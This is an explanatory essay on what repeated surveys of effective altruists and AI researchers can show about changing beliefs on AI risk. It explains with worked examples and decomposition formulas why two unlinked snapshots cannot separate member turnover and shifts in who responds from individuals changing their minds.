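# What repeated surveys of the AI safety and effective altruism communities can and cannot show about changing beliefs

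## What do these surveys ask, and of whom?

Effective altruism (EA) is a social movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, including human extinction. Many people belong to both. Since the mid-2010s, several teams have surveyed effective altruists, AI researchers and people who work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). The teams ask how much priority AI risk deserves, how likely disaster is, and how soon machines will match human workers. Readers often take the results as a record of people changing their minds.

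Two results most encourage that reading. In the EA Survey, the recurring survey of effective altruists, the rating of AI risk has climbed steadily and now shares first place with global health and poverty. About 70% of respondents to the 2024 survey rated each of the two a top or near-top priority (Ballan 2026, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*). AI researchers' forecasts changed faster. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compared two surveys taken fourteen months apart. Both asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

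Both comparisons are between the average answers of two groups of respondents, without tracking how each person's answers changed. People may have changed their minds, but an average can also rise because some members left and others joined, or because a different part of the same community answered the survey this time.

The explanation determines what the trend is evidence of. If a thousand researchers watched a year of progress and most of them moved their forecasts earlier, the trend is evidence about AI, or at least about how well-informed people interpret that progress. If those researchers kept their old forecasts and newcomers with earlier dates joined the field, the trend mainly reflects who now works in it. Someone who would shorten their own forecast in response to the first kind of trend would be mistaken to do so in response to the second.

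Ballan notes that cause priorities shape funding decisions and research agendas in EA, and argues that tracking them helps distinguish short-term reactions to events from "deeper shifts in worldview". But a community's worldview can also shift because its membership changes, even if no member changes their mind, and this calls for a different response. A funder who learns that experienced members found the case for AI risk persuasive has some reason to look at the case again, whereas one who learns that the members who cared most about global poverty have left has a retention problem to look into.

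A common worry in these communities is "evaporative cooling", in which sceptics leave a group that no longer suits them and the group's average concern rises even though nobody has become more concerned.

Recruitment can also affect survey results. Olvera, a commentator who has been around the movement since 2017, observes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that AI safety has built its own pipelines for bringing in new people, many of whom join because they care about AI, not because of EA. This could raise or lower the EA Survey's rating of AI risk. If the newcomers come to consider themselves effective altruists and fill in the survey, they raise the rating. If they regard AI safety as a separate movement, as Olvera thinks it is becoming, the survey misses a group of very concerned people and the rating is lower than it would otherwise be.

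A trend caused by newcomers can still contain information about AI. Someone who took a job in AI safety because ChatGPT alarmed them did change their mind in response to evidence, but they did so before any survey of the community could record the change. How much we can learn about AI from such a trend depends on why people joined, which an average doesn't show.

### The basic terms

In a hypothetical choir of 40 singers, the conductor hands out slips of paper asking whether the choir should sing more modern music. Of the 30 singers who respond, 12 want more. When the conductor asks again a year later, 18 of 30 respondents want more.

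Each round of slips is a *wave*. If the slips carry no names, the two waves form a *repeated cross-section*. The conductor asks the same or similar questions of whoever is there each time, but can't link one person's answers across waves. If the conductor records names and returns to the same singers, the survey is a *panel*, and the conductor can compare each singer's two slips.

Singers who belong to the choir in both springs are *stayers*. Those who belong only in the first are *leavers*, and those who belong only in the second are *joiners*. Each time, ten of the forty singers did not fill in a slip, and we can't tell from the slips alone whether someone who skipped the second round is a stayer or a leaver.

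A survey's *sampling frame* is the list or set of channels used to invite people to take it. If researchers email everyone on a membership list, the frame is precise and they can calculate what share of members replied. Posting the invitation on a forum gives them a loose frame, because nobody can tell how many people read it.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a research organisation that studies prediction, has run a panel on AI since 2025. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) had completed both the first wave and the eighth, about nine months later. The Institute could therefore count how many of them had raised their estimate of AI's impact and how many had lowered it. Readers can't make that count from the headline trends in the surveys below.

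### Three bodies of data

| | EA Survey | Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) | Polls of alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may answer | Anyone who identifies with EA or takes part in it, however loosely | Recent authors at leading AI venues: two venues up to 2022, six in 2023 | People in alignment or AI safety, as each pollster draws the line |
| How they hear of it | Open link, spread through community channels | Individual email, with a $50 payment in 2023 | Varies from poll to poll |
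| Years | 2014, 2015, 2017–2020, 2022, 2024 | 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 | One-off |
| Rough size | 3,600 in 2022; 2,100 in 2024 | 738 in 2022; 2,778 in 2023 | Dozens to low hundreds |
| Answers linked across waves? | Not in the headline trends, though organisers can match some people by email | Not in the published comparisons | No |

The EA Survey began in 2014 as a project of Rethink Charity, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities now runs it. It has not run every year, although the index page for the series, *Effective Altruism Survey*, describes it as annual. The volunteers who ran the early waves did not manage to organise one in 2016, and there was no full survey in 2021, 2023 or 2025. The 2024 wave appears to be the latest with public results as of December 2026.

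In its question about causes, respondents choose how much of the movement's resources each cause should receive, with five options from none at all to "top priority". Their ratings of AI are related to how much they worry about it, but they aren't a direct measure of that worry. A respondent whose fear of AI hasn't changed might rate it higher after deciding that the field could use more money, or lower after deciding that it has plenty.

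The survey samples people who see it announced and choose to respond. In 2022 about 29% of respondents came through the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and 21% through 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Another 12% followed a link shared by an earlier respondent, and 8% came from an email to people who had taken part before. The mix changes between waves, partly because of which organisation announces the survey first. Rethink Priorities expects highly engaged people to be more likely to answer, which is plausible, but it can't correct for this by weighting the results, because nobody has a list of effective altruists that would show the makeup of the whole community.

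ESPAI comes much closer to having a full list of the people it wants to survey. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists everyone who published at the chosen venues in the previous year and writes to each of them. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the organisers found email addresses for 20,066 authors, or 92% of the names they had collected. Of those addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that strong feelings about risk would have less influence on who took part. The EA Survey has no comparable response rate.

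Even when the list is precise, the people on it change from one wave to the next. An author who published at one of the venues in 2021 but at none of them in 2022 was eligible for the 2022 wave but not the 2023 one, while someone with a first paper in 2022 became eligible for the 2023 wave. This turnover is part of the design and would have occurred even without the move from two venues to six. Grace and colleagues carefully attribute the shift in forecasts to "a similar participant pool", which is a claim about the group.

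The headline date of 2047 comes from an average of fitted curves, not from a typical respondent's answer. Half of those who received the HLMI question gave the number of years until they thought HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and the other half gave the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The organisers fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers, averaged the 1,714 curves, and took the year in which the average crossed 50%. Even if the same people answered every survey, that year could move because a few of them revised their answers a lot or because many revised them a little.

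The series has a fourth wave, from 2024. Katja Grace, the survey's lead organiser, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that its results were "coming soon", but as of December 2026 they do not seem to be public, and there is no sign of a later wave. The newest public ESPAI answers therefore date from October 2023.

Different teams have polled alignment researchers at different times, each with its own wording and its own definition of an alignment researcher, so these polls are not waves of a single survey. One-off surveys of neighbouring groups illustrate why such results are hard to compare. Grace and colleagues review a 2022 survey in which 36% of researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war this century. They also review a 2023 survey in which 17% of computer science professors were pessimistic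 about where "we will land with AI in the end". These figures don't show that concern halved in a year, because both the respondents and the questions were different.

### Why organisers ask afresh each time

Panels can show who changed their mind, but the main surveys don't use them because the organisers mostly want to know what the community is like now. Dullaghan (2020), in *EA Survey 2019 Series*, calls the survey an "annual snapshot" of the community. An organisation can use a snapshot to decide which events to run or to see which newcomers it is failing to reach. For those purposes, it doesn't matter whether today's members held the same views three years ago.

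A panel also misses people who join the community after recruitment. If Rethink Priorities had recruited a thousand effective altruists in 2015 and surveyed only them ever since, by 2024 it would know a great deal about how that group had changed but nothing about later arrivals, including everyone who came in through the AI safety pipelines that Olvera describes. Organisers can add new members to a panel, but then they still have to find and persuade new people at every wave, as well as keep the old ones.

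Keeping earlier respondents is hard. *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time* (2017) reports that the survey's organisers could match only 184 people between the 2015 and 2017 waves, fewer than one in ten of those who had answered in 2015. Those waves were not designed as a panel, and a match required the same email address both times, so a purpose-built panel would surely do better. But the losses in a panel are rarely random. People who have lost interest in EA have little reason to answer another EA survey, and they are the people whose changes of mind an analyst would want to see.

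Linking answers also raises privacy concerns, because it requires something that identifies the respondent. Respondents may reasonably dislike that in a survey that covers their donations, their mental health and their opinion of the organisations they work for. The 2017 analysis matched people through hashed email addresses, which are addresses scrambled into codes. Even so, a record that follows one person through several waves is easier to trace back to that person than a single anonymous form, particularly in a community where many people know each other. This affects what organisers can publish. AI Impacts has made the anonymised ESPAI responses public online. According to *Please Take the 2020 EA Survey* (Wildeford, 2020), Rethink Priorities stopped releasing an anonymised dataset with the 2020 wave. In the same wave it began to share responses, including names and email addresses,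 with the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations, unless respondents opted out.

Finally, being on a panel can itself change people. The Forecasting Research Institute's panellists forecast the course of AI every month, so they may end up thinking about it more, and differently, than colleagues who never signed up. Surveying a new sample each time mostly avoids this.

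These are good reasons to keep running cross-sections, but a survey can stay open to everyone and still let willing respondents link their answers from one wave to the next. The EA Survey already has some of the means to do this. In 2024, its organisers offered to pre-fill part of the form for people who had taken the 2022 survey and agreed to have their responses linked.

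## Why can two snapshots not tell turnover from changed minds?

Suppose a community has 1,000 members, every member answers a survey honestly, and the share who rank AI as the top cause rises from 40% in one wave to 50% in the next. Even with complete and honest answers, the two percentages don't show whether any member changed their mind. Real surveys of effective altruists and AI researchers fall far short of these conditions.

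To see why, split the community into groups. At wave 1 it consists of stayers and leavers, so its average is a blend of the stayers' average and the leavers' average, each weighted by the size of the group. At wave 2 it consists of the same stayers and the joiners, and its average is a blend of those two. Write S1 and S2 for the stayers' averages at the two waves, L for the leavers' average and J for the joiners'. Let *l* be the share of wave 1 members who leave, and *j* the share of wave 2 members who are new. Then:

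wave 1 average = (1 − *l*) × S1 + *l* × L

wave 2 average = (1 − *j*) × S2 + *j* × J

The right-hand side of the first line equals S1 + *l*(L − S1), and that of the second equals S2 + *j*(J − S2). Subtracting the first from the second gives:

**change in the average = (S2 − S1) + *j*(J − S2) + *l*(S1 − L)**

The term S2 − S1 is the average within-person change among stayers. The term *j*(J − S2) is positive when joiners are keener on AI than stayers. The term *l*(S1 − L) is positive when leavers were less keen than stayers, an effect known as evaporative cooling.

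Economists use the same equation to study firms. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, split the growth of an industry's productivity into the parts due to surviving firms, new firms and firms that closed. They could calculate every term because their data on Slovenian manufacturing showed which firms had survived. Someone with two unlinked snapshots of a community knows only the two averages, and so has two equations with six unknowns.

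### Three communities with the same headline

Here are three invented communities of 1,000 people. In each, 400 members put AI first at wave 1 and 500 do at wave 2.

| | Community A | Community B | Community C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 1,000 | 800 | 700 |
| Stayers who put AI first, wave 1 → wave 2 | 400 → 500 | 350 → 350 | 300 → 270 |
| Leavers (AI supporters among them) | 0 | 200 (50) | 300 (100) |
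| Joiners (AI supporters among them) | 0 | 200 (150) | 300 (230) |
| Within-person change, S2 − S1 | +10 points | 0 | −4.3 points |
| Joiners' term | 0 | +6.25 points | +11.4 points |
| Leavers' term | 0 | +3.75 points | +2.9 points |
| Change in the average | +10 points | +10 points | +10 points |

In A nobody leaves or joins, and a net 100 people switch to preferring AI. In B nobody changes their mind, and the whole rise comes from turnover, because most leavers preferred other causes and most joiners prefer AI.

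In C, the people who were there throughout became slightly less convinced, but a large group of enthusiastic newcomers more than offset this. "The community is prioritising AI more" is true of C, but a reader would be wrong to infer that existing members had found the arguments persuasive.

So the two snapshots cannot show even which direction the stayers moved. The same problem occurs in real data. The Dutch death rate rose from 8.63 to 8.70 deaths per thousand people between 1991 and 1997. Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2002), in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, calculate that death rates at given ages were falling on average, which lowered the overall rate by 0.075 a year, but the population was ageing, which raised it by 0.087 a year.

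Turnover and changed minds can also push election results in opposite directions. *Not by turnout alone* (Hill, Hopkins and Huber, 2021) examines the swing between the 2012 and 2016 US presidential elections in six states. It estimates that in Michigan, Ohio and Pennsylvania, people who voted both times moved towards the Republicans, while the change in who turned out helped the Democrats. The overall swing towards the Republicans in those three states therefore understated the shift among repeat voters. In Nevada and Georgia, the change in who voted mattered more than vote switching.

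They could attempt this because American states keep lists of who voted in each election, which gave them a good measure of turnover. But the secret ballot hid how each person had voted, so they had to infer vote switching from results in about 30,000 small voting districts. They say they haven't solved the problem of inferring individual behaviour from group totals. Effective altruism has no register of members from which to make an equivalent list.

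Even with complete data, the analyst would still have some choices to make. In C, the stayers' average fell by 4.3 points. But stayers are only 70% of the community, and the net 30 supporters that AI lost among them are 3% of all members, so one could equally well say that stayers lowered the total by 3 points. Two older methods that Melitz and Polanec discuss count it this second way, because they compare every group with an overall average instead of with the stayers. In C, joiners add 9.5 points and leavers 3.5 under one of these methods, and 11 and 2 under the other. All the versions add up to 10. In the Slovenian data, the choice of method changed the result by up to 10 percentage points of productivity growth over five years. To interpret a claim that turnover explains "60% of the rise", readers therefore need to know which method was used.

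Melitz and Polanec prefer the version in the equation above because its stayers' term is the change that would have occurred without any entry or exit. In a community, we can't safely read it that way, because stayers talk to joiners. If 50 long-standing members take up AI because 100 newcomers persuaded them, those 50 count as within-person change, although without the newcomers they would have kept their old view. The equation divides the change in the average among stayers, joiners and leavers, but it doesn't explain why anyone's answers changed.

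### How much could turnover hide?

The totals do limit what the stayers could have believed. Suppose the community goes from 40% to 50% as before, and an analyst learns from another source that 300 members left and 300 joined. At most 300 of the 400 AI supporters at wave 1 can have left, so between 100 and 400 of the 700 stayers supported AI. That puts S1 between 14% and 57%. The same reasoning at wave 2, with 500 supporters and 300 joiners, puts S2 between 29% and 71%.

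The change in support among stayers therefore lies somewhere between −29 points (from 57% down to 29%) and +57 points (from 14% up to 71%). The largest fall would occur if every leaver was a sceptic and every joiner is a supporter, and the largest rise if every leaver was a supporter and every joiner is a sceptic.

These limits come from a formula that Duncan and Davis published in 1953 for working out how a racial group voted, given only the vote totals and the group's share of the voters in each district. *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification* (Jiang, King and colleagues, 2018) sets out the formula. If a share T of everyone supports something, and a share X of everyone is outside the group of interest, then support within the group is at least the larger of (T − X)/(1 − X) and zero, and at most the smaller of T/(1 − X) and one. For the stayers, X at wave 1 is the share who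 then leave, and X at wave 2 is the share who are new. The limits are so wide because the formula assumes nothing about how people behave.

When equal numbers join and leave, a simpler equation shows what the answer depends on. Let *t* be the share of members who are replaced. Then:

**change in the average = (1 − *t*)(S2 − S1) + *t*(J − L)**

With the total and the turnover known, one unknown remains, the gap between joiners' and leavers' support. For a 10-point rise with 30% turnover, it works out like this:

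| Joiners' support minus leavers' support | Stayers' change |
|---|---|
| −100 points | +57 points |
| 0 | +14 points |
| +20 points | +6 points |
| +33 points | 0 |
| +50 points | −7 points |
| +100 points | −29 points |

If the joiners hold the same views the leavers did, the stayers' average rose by more than the overall average, because the 70% of members who stayed account for the whole rise. If the joiners' average is 33 points higher than the leavers' was, the stayers' average did not change.

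By the same equation, turnover can account for all of a rise in support only if the turnover rate multiplied by the gap in support between newcomers and leavers is at least as large as the rise. That gap can't exceed 100 points, so a rise guarantees that stayers moved upward only if it is larger than the percentage of members replaced. If support rises by 10 points while 9% of members are replaced, some stayers must have become supporters. If 10% are replaced, the stayers may not have changed their minds at all, because everyone who left may have been a sceptic and everyone who joined a supporter.

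Growth weakens the inference too. Suppose nobody leaves the original 1,000 and 200 AI supporters join. Support goes from 400 out of 1,000 to 600 out of 1,200, again a rise from 40% to 50%, even though nobody changed their mind. If the community doubles, nobody leaves, and overall support rises by the same amount, support among the original members could have changed by anywhere from −40 to +60 points.

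An analyst can narrow the range by assuming something about the people who come and go. For example, someone who assumes that joiners are at most 20 points keener than leavers were can conclude from the table that the stayers rose by at least 6 points. That assumption may be sensible, but it has to come from outside the two snapshots. So does the turnover figure, because the waves are unlinked. In the 40%-to-50% example, once 60% of members have been replaced, the stayers' change could be anything from −100 to +100 points, so the snapshots alone don't limit it at all.

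### Moves that cancel out

Even without turnover, the averages don't show exactly how many members changed their minds. In community A, where everybody stays, support for AI rises from 400 to 500 of the 1,000 members. Perhaps 100 members took up AI and the other 900 kept their view. Or perhaps all 400 original supporters dropped AI while 500 of the other 600 members took it up. The totals fit both cases and everything in between, so the share of the community that switched to AI could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, and the share that changed its answer in either direction anywhere from 10% to 90%.

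Net change is 10 points in all of these cases, but gross change, which counts everyone who moved, varies ninefold. The difference matters for judging how firmly members hold their views. If 100 people moved one way and nobody moved back, something seems to have persuaded them. If 900 people switched sides, they may have weak opinions or may be reading the question differently each time, and the 10-point net change would be poor evidence of anything.

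We should expect changes of mind in opposite directions to partly cancel out. In a teaching example from SSRIC, which publishes course material on social research, 100 people go from favouring a change to opposing it over six years, while 115 go the other way. A trend built from separate samples would show only the small difference. Gelman, Goel and colleagues note in *The Mythical Swing Voter* (2016) that panel surveys of voters generally show much more gross change than net change, because moves in opposite directions offset each other.

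Statistical methods are poor at identifying the likeliest explanation from only the totals for a single community. *The Marginal Likelihood of two-way tables and Ecological Inference* (2025) examines the case where an analyst knows how many people gave each answer at two times but not who moved. Plackett examined the simplest version, with two possible answers, in 1977 and found the results "inconclusive". The 2025 paper shows that the local peaks of the likelihood lie at extreme tables. With two answers, these are the tables with the fewest or the most switchers the totals permit, so an analyst who reported the "best-fitting" table would be reporting one end of the range.

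### Why a larger sample does not help

Surveying more people can address some doubts about a survey. If 1,000 randomly chosen members of a much larger community answer at each wave, a measured rise of 10 points has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. With 100,000 at each wave, the margin shrinks to less than half a point.

Everyone in the three communities above answered, so the results had no margin of error. Surveying more people therefore could not narrow the range from −29 to +57 points.

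Econometricians distinguish statistical problems from identification problems. A quantity is *identified* if an unlimited sample, combined with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. In this example, the change in the community's average is identified, but the stayers' change is not. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, traces the distinction to Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed asking what a researcher could conclude if they knew the full probability distribution behind the observations. Whatever would still be unknown is a problem of identification. Manski writes that statistical problems shrink as observations accumulate, but identification problems "cannot be solved by gathering more of the same kind of data". They require stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

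A larger sample can even mislead here, because a small margin of error can make readers trust whatever explanation accompanies the trend. The margin applies only to the total, not to how much of the change came from turnover or from people changing their minds.

Manski and Horowitz (1995), in *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data*, show that when some observations are contaminated, researchers can often put bounds on an average they can't determine exactly. For someone studying stayers, the joiners in the second wave are this kind of contamination.

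Researchers have also found ways to tighten such limits. Jiang and colleagues tested their method on 459 datasets with known true answers. Where the data fitted their rules, the method narrowed the Duncan and Davis limits by about 45% on average, and the narrower limits still contained the truth more than 97% of the time. But the method needs many small units (their datasets had over 5,000 on average) with different mixes of people, and it assumes that behaviour varies linearly with the mix. Applying it to effective altruism would take thousands of local groups, each with a known rate of turnover.

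Dang, Lanjouw and colleagues (2014) studied a problem closer to this one in *Using Repeated Cross-Sections to Explore Movements Into and Out of Poverty*. They wanted to know how many families had escaped poverty and how many had fallen into it, but their surveys questioned different families each time. They adapted a technique for predicting poverty from other information about a household to estimate upper and lower limits on the movement in each direction. In Vietnam and Indonesia, where they could check the results against panel data, the true figures generally fell between the limits. Repeated cross-sections can therefore provide some information about individual movement when the questionnaire collects suitable background facts. For a community with turnover, the year each respondent joined is an obvious candidate.

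### The same people, a different set of replies

So far everyone has answered the survey. In practice most people don't, and a change in who answers can produce a trend by itself.

A fourth invented community has 1,000 members, 400 of them AI supporters, and nobody joins, leaves or changes their mind. At wave 1, 30% of supporters and 30% of the others respond, which gives 120 supporters among 300 replies, or 40%. Before wave 2, AI has been in the news. Supporters are now more eager to respond, and their response rate rises to 36%, while the others are less eager and their rate falls to 24%. That gives 144 supporters among 288 replies, or 50%. The number of replies has hardly changed, which might reassure the organisers, and the headline result is the same as in A, B and C.

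Vaupel and Canudas Romo list faulty data, ahead of direct change and changed composition, as an explanation for a changed average. A change in response composition counts as faulty data in the sense that the community's true average hasn't moved. But a reader who has only the two percentages can't distinguish it from turnover, because in both cases the second set of answers comes from a different mix of people.

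The best-documented example comes from the 2012 US presidential campaign. In mid-September, a Pew poll had Barack Obama ahead of Mitt Romney by 51% to 42%. After a televised debate that Obama was widely thought to have done badly in, Pew's next poll, in October, had them level at 46%. Commentators concluded that voters had switched. But Pew had also asked people whom they had voted for in 2008. Between the two polls, the share recalling a vote for Obama fell from 47% to 42%, and the share recalling a vote for his opponent John McCain rose from 32% to 37%. Since the 2008 votes themselves could not have changed, either the debate had altered people's memories or the October poll had reached more Republicans. Gelman and colleagues point out that separate samples can't show which happened.

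The researchers had a panel of tens of thousands of Xbox users, who had given their party, political outlook and 2008 vote before the debate and then answered questions about the election as often as they liked. Adjusted for age, sex, race, education and state, the daily results showed a six-point fall in support for Obama. When the researchers also adjusted for party, outlook and past vote, the fall shrank to two or three points. Most of the apparent fall occurred because fewer Democrats answered surveys for a couple of weeks, not because voters changed their minds. Among people who responded in both the week before and the week after the debate, an estimated 3% changed their choice, and only 0.5% switched from Obama to Romney.

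Their correction relied on two things that surveys of effective altruists mostly lack. The panellists had stated their allegiances before the debate, so it could not have influenced those answers, and a 2008 exit poll gave a reasonable picture of the whole electorate to adjust towards. Adjusting for demographics alone, as most pollsters did, left most of the false swing in place. Reweighting a survey about AI on age and gender may therefore leave similar false shifts.

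The lower the response rate, the less the replies alone can establish about everyone invited. If 15% of those invited reply, as in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and 40% of the replies say yes, then the share of all those invited who would say yes could in principle be anything from 6% to 91%. Both extremes are implausible, but ruling them out requires assuming that the people who replied resemble those who didn't, which the replies themselves cannot confirm. Measuring a trend requires only the weaker assumption that the survey's bias stays constant. If a survey overstates concern about AI by the same amount at every wave, the error cancels when one wave is subtracted from the next. A change in the bias would distort the trend, and could happen because a different organisation promoted the survey or because AI became a more exciting topic.

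Apparent changes of mind are sometimes real. In the 2025 elections in the United States, Democrats did better than they had in 2024. In New Jersey's governor race, for example, their share of the two-party vote was 57%, up from 53%. Some commentators put the gains down to Republicans staying at home. Strength In Numbers (2026), a newsletter on political data, checked the turnout records and found that, across the major races, the changed mix of voters explained only a minority of the gains and vote-switching explained most of them. Together with the mixed results across the six states in 2016, this gives no general reason to presume either explanation, so each trend needs its own evidence.

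### What two snapshots can settle

Repeated cross-sectional surveys measure net change in the community well, provided the mix of respondents is stable. UK Data Service's *Analysing change over time* recommends them for studying changes in populations and groups, but warns that they can't show change in individuals.

Two snapshots can also refute claims that are too strong. If good membership records show that only 5% of members were replaced, turnover cannot explain all of a 10-point rise in support. And in a community of constant size, a 10-point rise means that at least one member in ten either changed their mind or joined after the first survey.

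Snapshots of a community's views are enough for many purposes, including planning events and outreach. A journalist reporting what AI researchers expect mainly needs the latest survey wave, not the trend. A charity that depends on effective altruist donors loses the same amount of money whether its supporters changed their minds or left the community.

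## What explains the rise of AI risk in the Effective Altruism Survey?

In the 2024 EA Survey, AI risk tied for first place with global health and poverty. Of the roughly 1,850 people who rated causes, 35% called AI risk the "top priority", compared with 30% for global health and poverty.

*EA Survey 2017 Series Cause Area Preferences* (McCormick, 2017) reports that 601 people (41%) called global poverty the top priority, while 237 (16%) chose AI. About 63% of respondents in the San Francisco Bay Area rated AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 45% elsewhere. Fewer than 4% of respondents lived in the Bay Area, so the overall figure was also about 45%.

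Both surveys used a five-point scale. A 1 means the cause should get no resources, a 2 that it should get some but isn't a priority, and a 3 that it deserves significant resources but less than the top priorities. A 4 means "near-top priority" and a 5 "top priority". The average can therefore rise because people who opposed giving AI risk any resources come to accept some, or because lukewarm supporters become keen ones.

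| Wave | People who rated causes | Result for AI risk | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | – | – | Two answer options only |
| 2015 | – | About 16% wanted no resources for it | Five-point scale begins |
| 2017 | About 1,470 | 6% wanted no resources; about 45% top or near-top | Wording of some options still differed slightly |
| 2018 | 2,455 | Between 31% and 48% top or near-top | "Far future" split into several risks; respondents told to choose one top priority, though 16% chose more |
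| 2019 | At least 1,687 | Between 44% and 49% top or near-top | More than one top priority allowed |
| 2020 | – | Joint second-highest average | Two causes added, one dropped |
| 2022 | 2,964 to 3,143, depending on the cause | Among the highest averages, with global poverty | – |
| 2024 | About 1,850 | About 70% top or near-top | – |

Most of the rise at the top of the scale came after 2019. Dullaghan's figures imply that between 44% and about 49% of respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top cause that year, much the same as in 2017. That share then rose by 21 to 26 points in five years. The earlier change was at the bottom of the scale, where the share who wanted no resources for AI fell from 16% to 6%. McCormick takes this as support for the common belief that EA had become more accepting of AI. That may be right, but the share would also have fallen if sceptics had stopped answering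 the survey.

Comparisons between waves are rough. Sleegers and Moss (2023), in *EA Survey 2022: Demographics*, warn that the 2017 data often look odd compared with other years. Some earlier forms also had a "not sure" option, which could make the share of supporters look slightly smaller. But every wave has listed AI, and the wording of the rating options has been essentially the same since 2018, so format changes seem unlikely to explain a rise of more than 20 points.

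In absolute numbers, about 650 people called AI risk the top priority in 2024, up from 237 in 2017, while the number for global poverty fell slightly, from 601 to about 555. The number of people rating causes grew by about 380. These changes could have happened because some 400 people who prioritized AI risk joined and almost nobody changed their mind, or because several hundred people switched from poverty to AI risk and new poverty supporters took their place.

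### Turnover or events?

Climate change overtook AI risk in the number of "top priority" ratings between the 2018 and 2019 waves. Dullaghan, one of the survey's analysts, cautioned that "without longitudinal panel data" it was unclear whether the survey had reached a different part of the community, veterans had changed their preferences, or EA had recruited more people who cared about climate change.

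In *EA Survey 2020: Cause Prioritization*, Moss and Schmiess similarly warn that changes in the averages throughout the series, including the rise of AI risk, could have come from neartermists dropping out after earlier surveys and longtermists joining. Longtermists give priority to the long-run future, which often means preventing human extinction, and neartermists give priority to those alive now.

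Explanations of the 2024 results put more weight on outside events. Ballan writes that the shifts since 2015 "likely reflect" events such as COVID-19 and geopolitical shocks, along with the contraction of EA funding. Much of that contraction followed the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's biggest donors.

If these accounts are meant to explain why people changed their minds, they assume that respondents in different years were similar enough for the difference in their ratings to show how people reacted. But events can also change who belongs to EA and who answers the survey, so identifying an event doesn't tell us whether opinions, membership or survey participation changed. A pandemic might persuade a global health donor that preventing engineered viruses deserves more money. It might also bring virologists into EA, or make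 members who already worried about pandemics more eager to fill in a survey. After FTX collapsed, some members may have narrowed their priorities because there was less to spend, while others may have left.

Elsey and Moss (2024) report in *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* that AI risk's rating rose steadily from 2019 to 2022. The fall of FTX and the release of ChatGPT cannot account for much of that rise, because both happened during the 2022 survey, which ran in November and December of that year.

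Accounts of the other cause areas also differ. Ballan dates a broad peak in ratings to around 2020, whereas Elsey and Moss describe ratings for biosecurity and nuclear security as climbing sharply between the 2020 and 2022 waves. They suggest the pandemic and the war in Ukraine as possible reasons, but only tentatively, because ratings for several other cause areas rose over the same period. They add that EA organisations may have been placing more emphasis on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-run potential) as a group.

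Promotion of that kind could persuade existing members, but it could also attract different newcomers. Elsey and Moss report a supplementary survey of about 600 people in the winter of 2023–24. It asked respondents whether they would have got involved if EA had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time. About 57% of those who answered thought it at least probable that they would have, but 32% thought it more likely that they would not. People are poor judges of what they would have done, but if even half of the 32% are right, a movement that talks more about AI will recruit more people who already care about it.

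However, if longtermists had simply replaced neartermists, support for global poverty as a cause should have fallen. Instead, the share of respondents who rated it top or near-top rose from 62% in 2019 to about 70% in 2024. Part of that increase may come from the cause's label, which now mentions health as well as poverty. Even so, many of the people behind the rise in support for AI risk must also rate global poverty highly. Such overlap is common in EA, where 26% of respondents in 2022 gave their highest rating to both a longtermist and a neartermist cause.

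Hurford and Barnett (2017) also found direct evidence that some people changed their minds in the early years. The respondents they could match across the 2015 and 2017 waves moved, on balance, towards prioritising AI risk.

### Did a more engaged sample raise the rating?

Since 2019 the survey has asked people how engaged they are with EA, on a five-level scale from none to high. Respondents on the top two levels, whom the analysts call highly engaged, made up 44% of the sample in 2019, 49% in 2020 and 55% in 2022. They rate AI risk higher than other respondents do. In 2022 it was their top-rated cause on average, while less engaged respondents rated global poverty above it.

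A reader of Elsey and Moss's report asked whether this shift could be driving the trends. The survey team replied that it should raise the ratings of causes that highly engaged people favour, but that AI risk's rating had also risen within both groups. So the shift can't fully explain the rise from 2019 to 2022.

*Standardisation*, a method that demographers use to compare populations with different age structures, gives an idea of how much the mix contributed. The analyst holds each group's average fixed, changes only the groups' shares of the sample, and sees how far the overall average moves. Let *h* be the share of highly engaged respondents, H their average rating of AI risk and L the average among everyone else. Then:

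overall average = *h* × H + (1 − *h*) × L

If H and L stay the same, then:

**change due to the mix = change in *h* × (H − L)**

Suppose that, on a five-point scale, highly engaged people rate AI risk at 3.7 on average and everyone else rates it at 3.2. If the highly engaged share of the sample rises from 44% to 55%, the overall average rises from 3.42 to 3.475, an increase of 0.055 points.

The half-point gap is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. A full-point gap would double the effect to 0.11 points. For the mix alone to raise the average by 0.3 points, the gap would have to be 2.7 points, with highly engaged people near the top of the scale and everyone else near the bottom.

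The same method also works for the rise from 2019 to 2024. The 2024 survey asked respondents how they would divide EA's resources. Highly engaged people allocated an average of 29.6% to near-term work that helps humans, and the rest allocated 45.8%. The overall average was 36.6%, so about 57% of those who answered must have been highly engaged. That means the highly engaged share rose by about 13 points from 2019 to 2024, and nearly all of that rise came before 2022.

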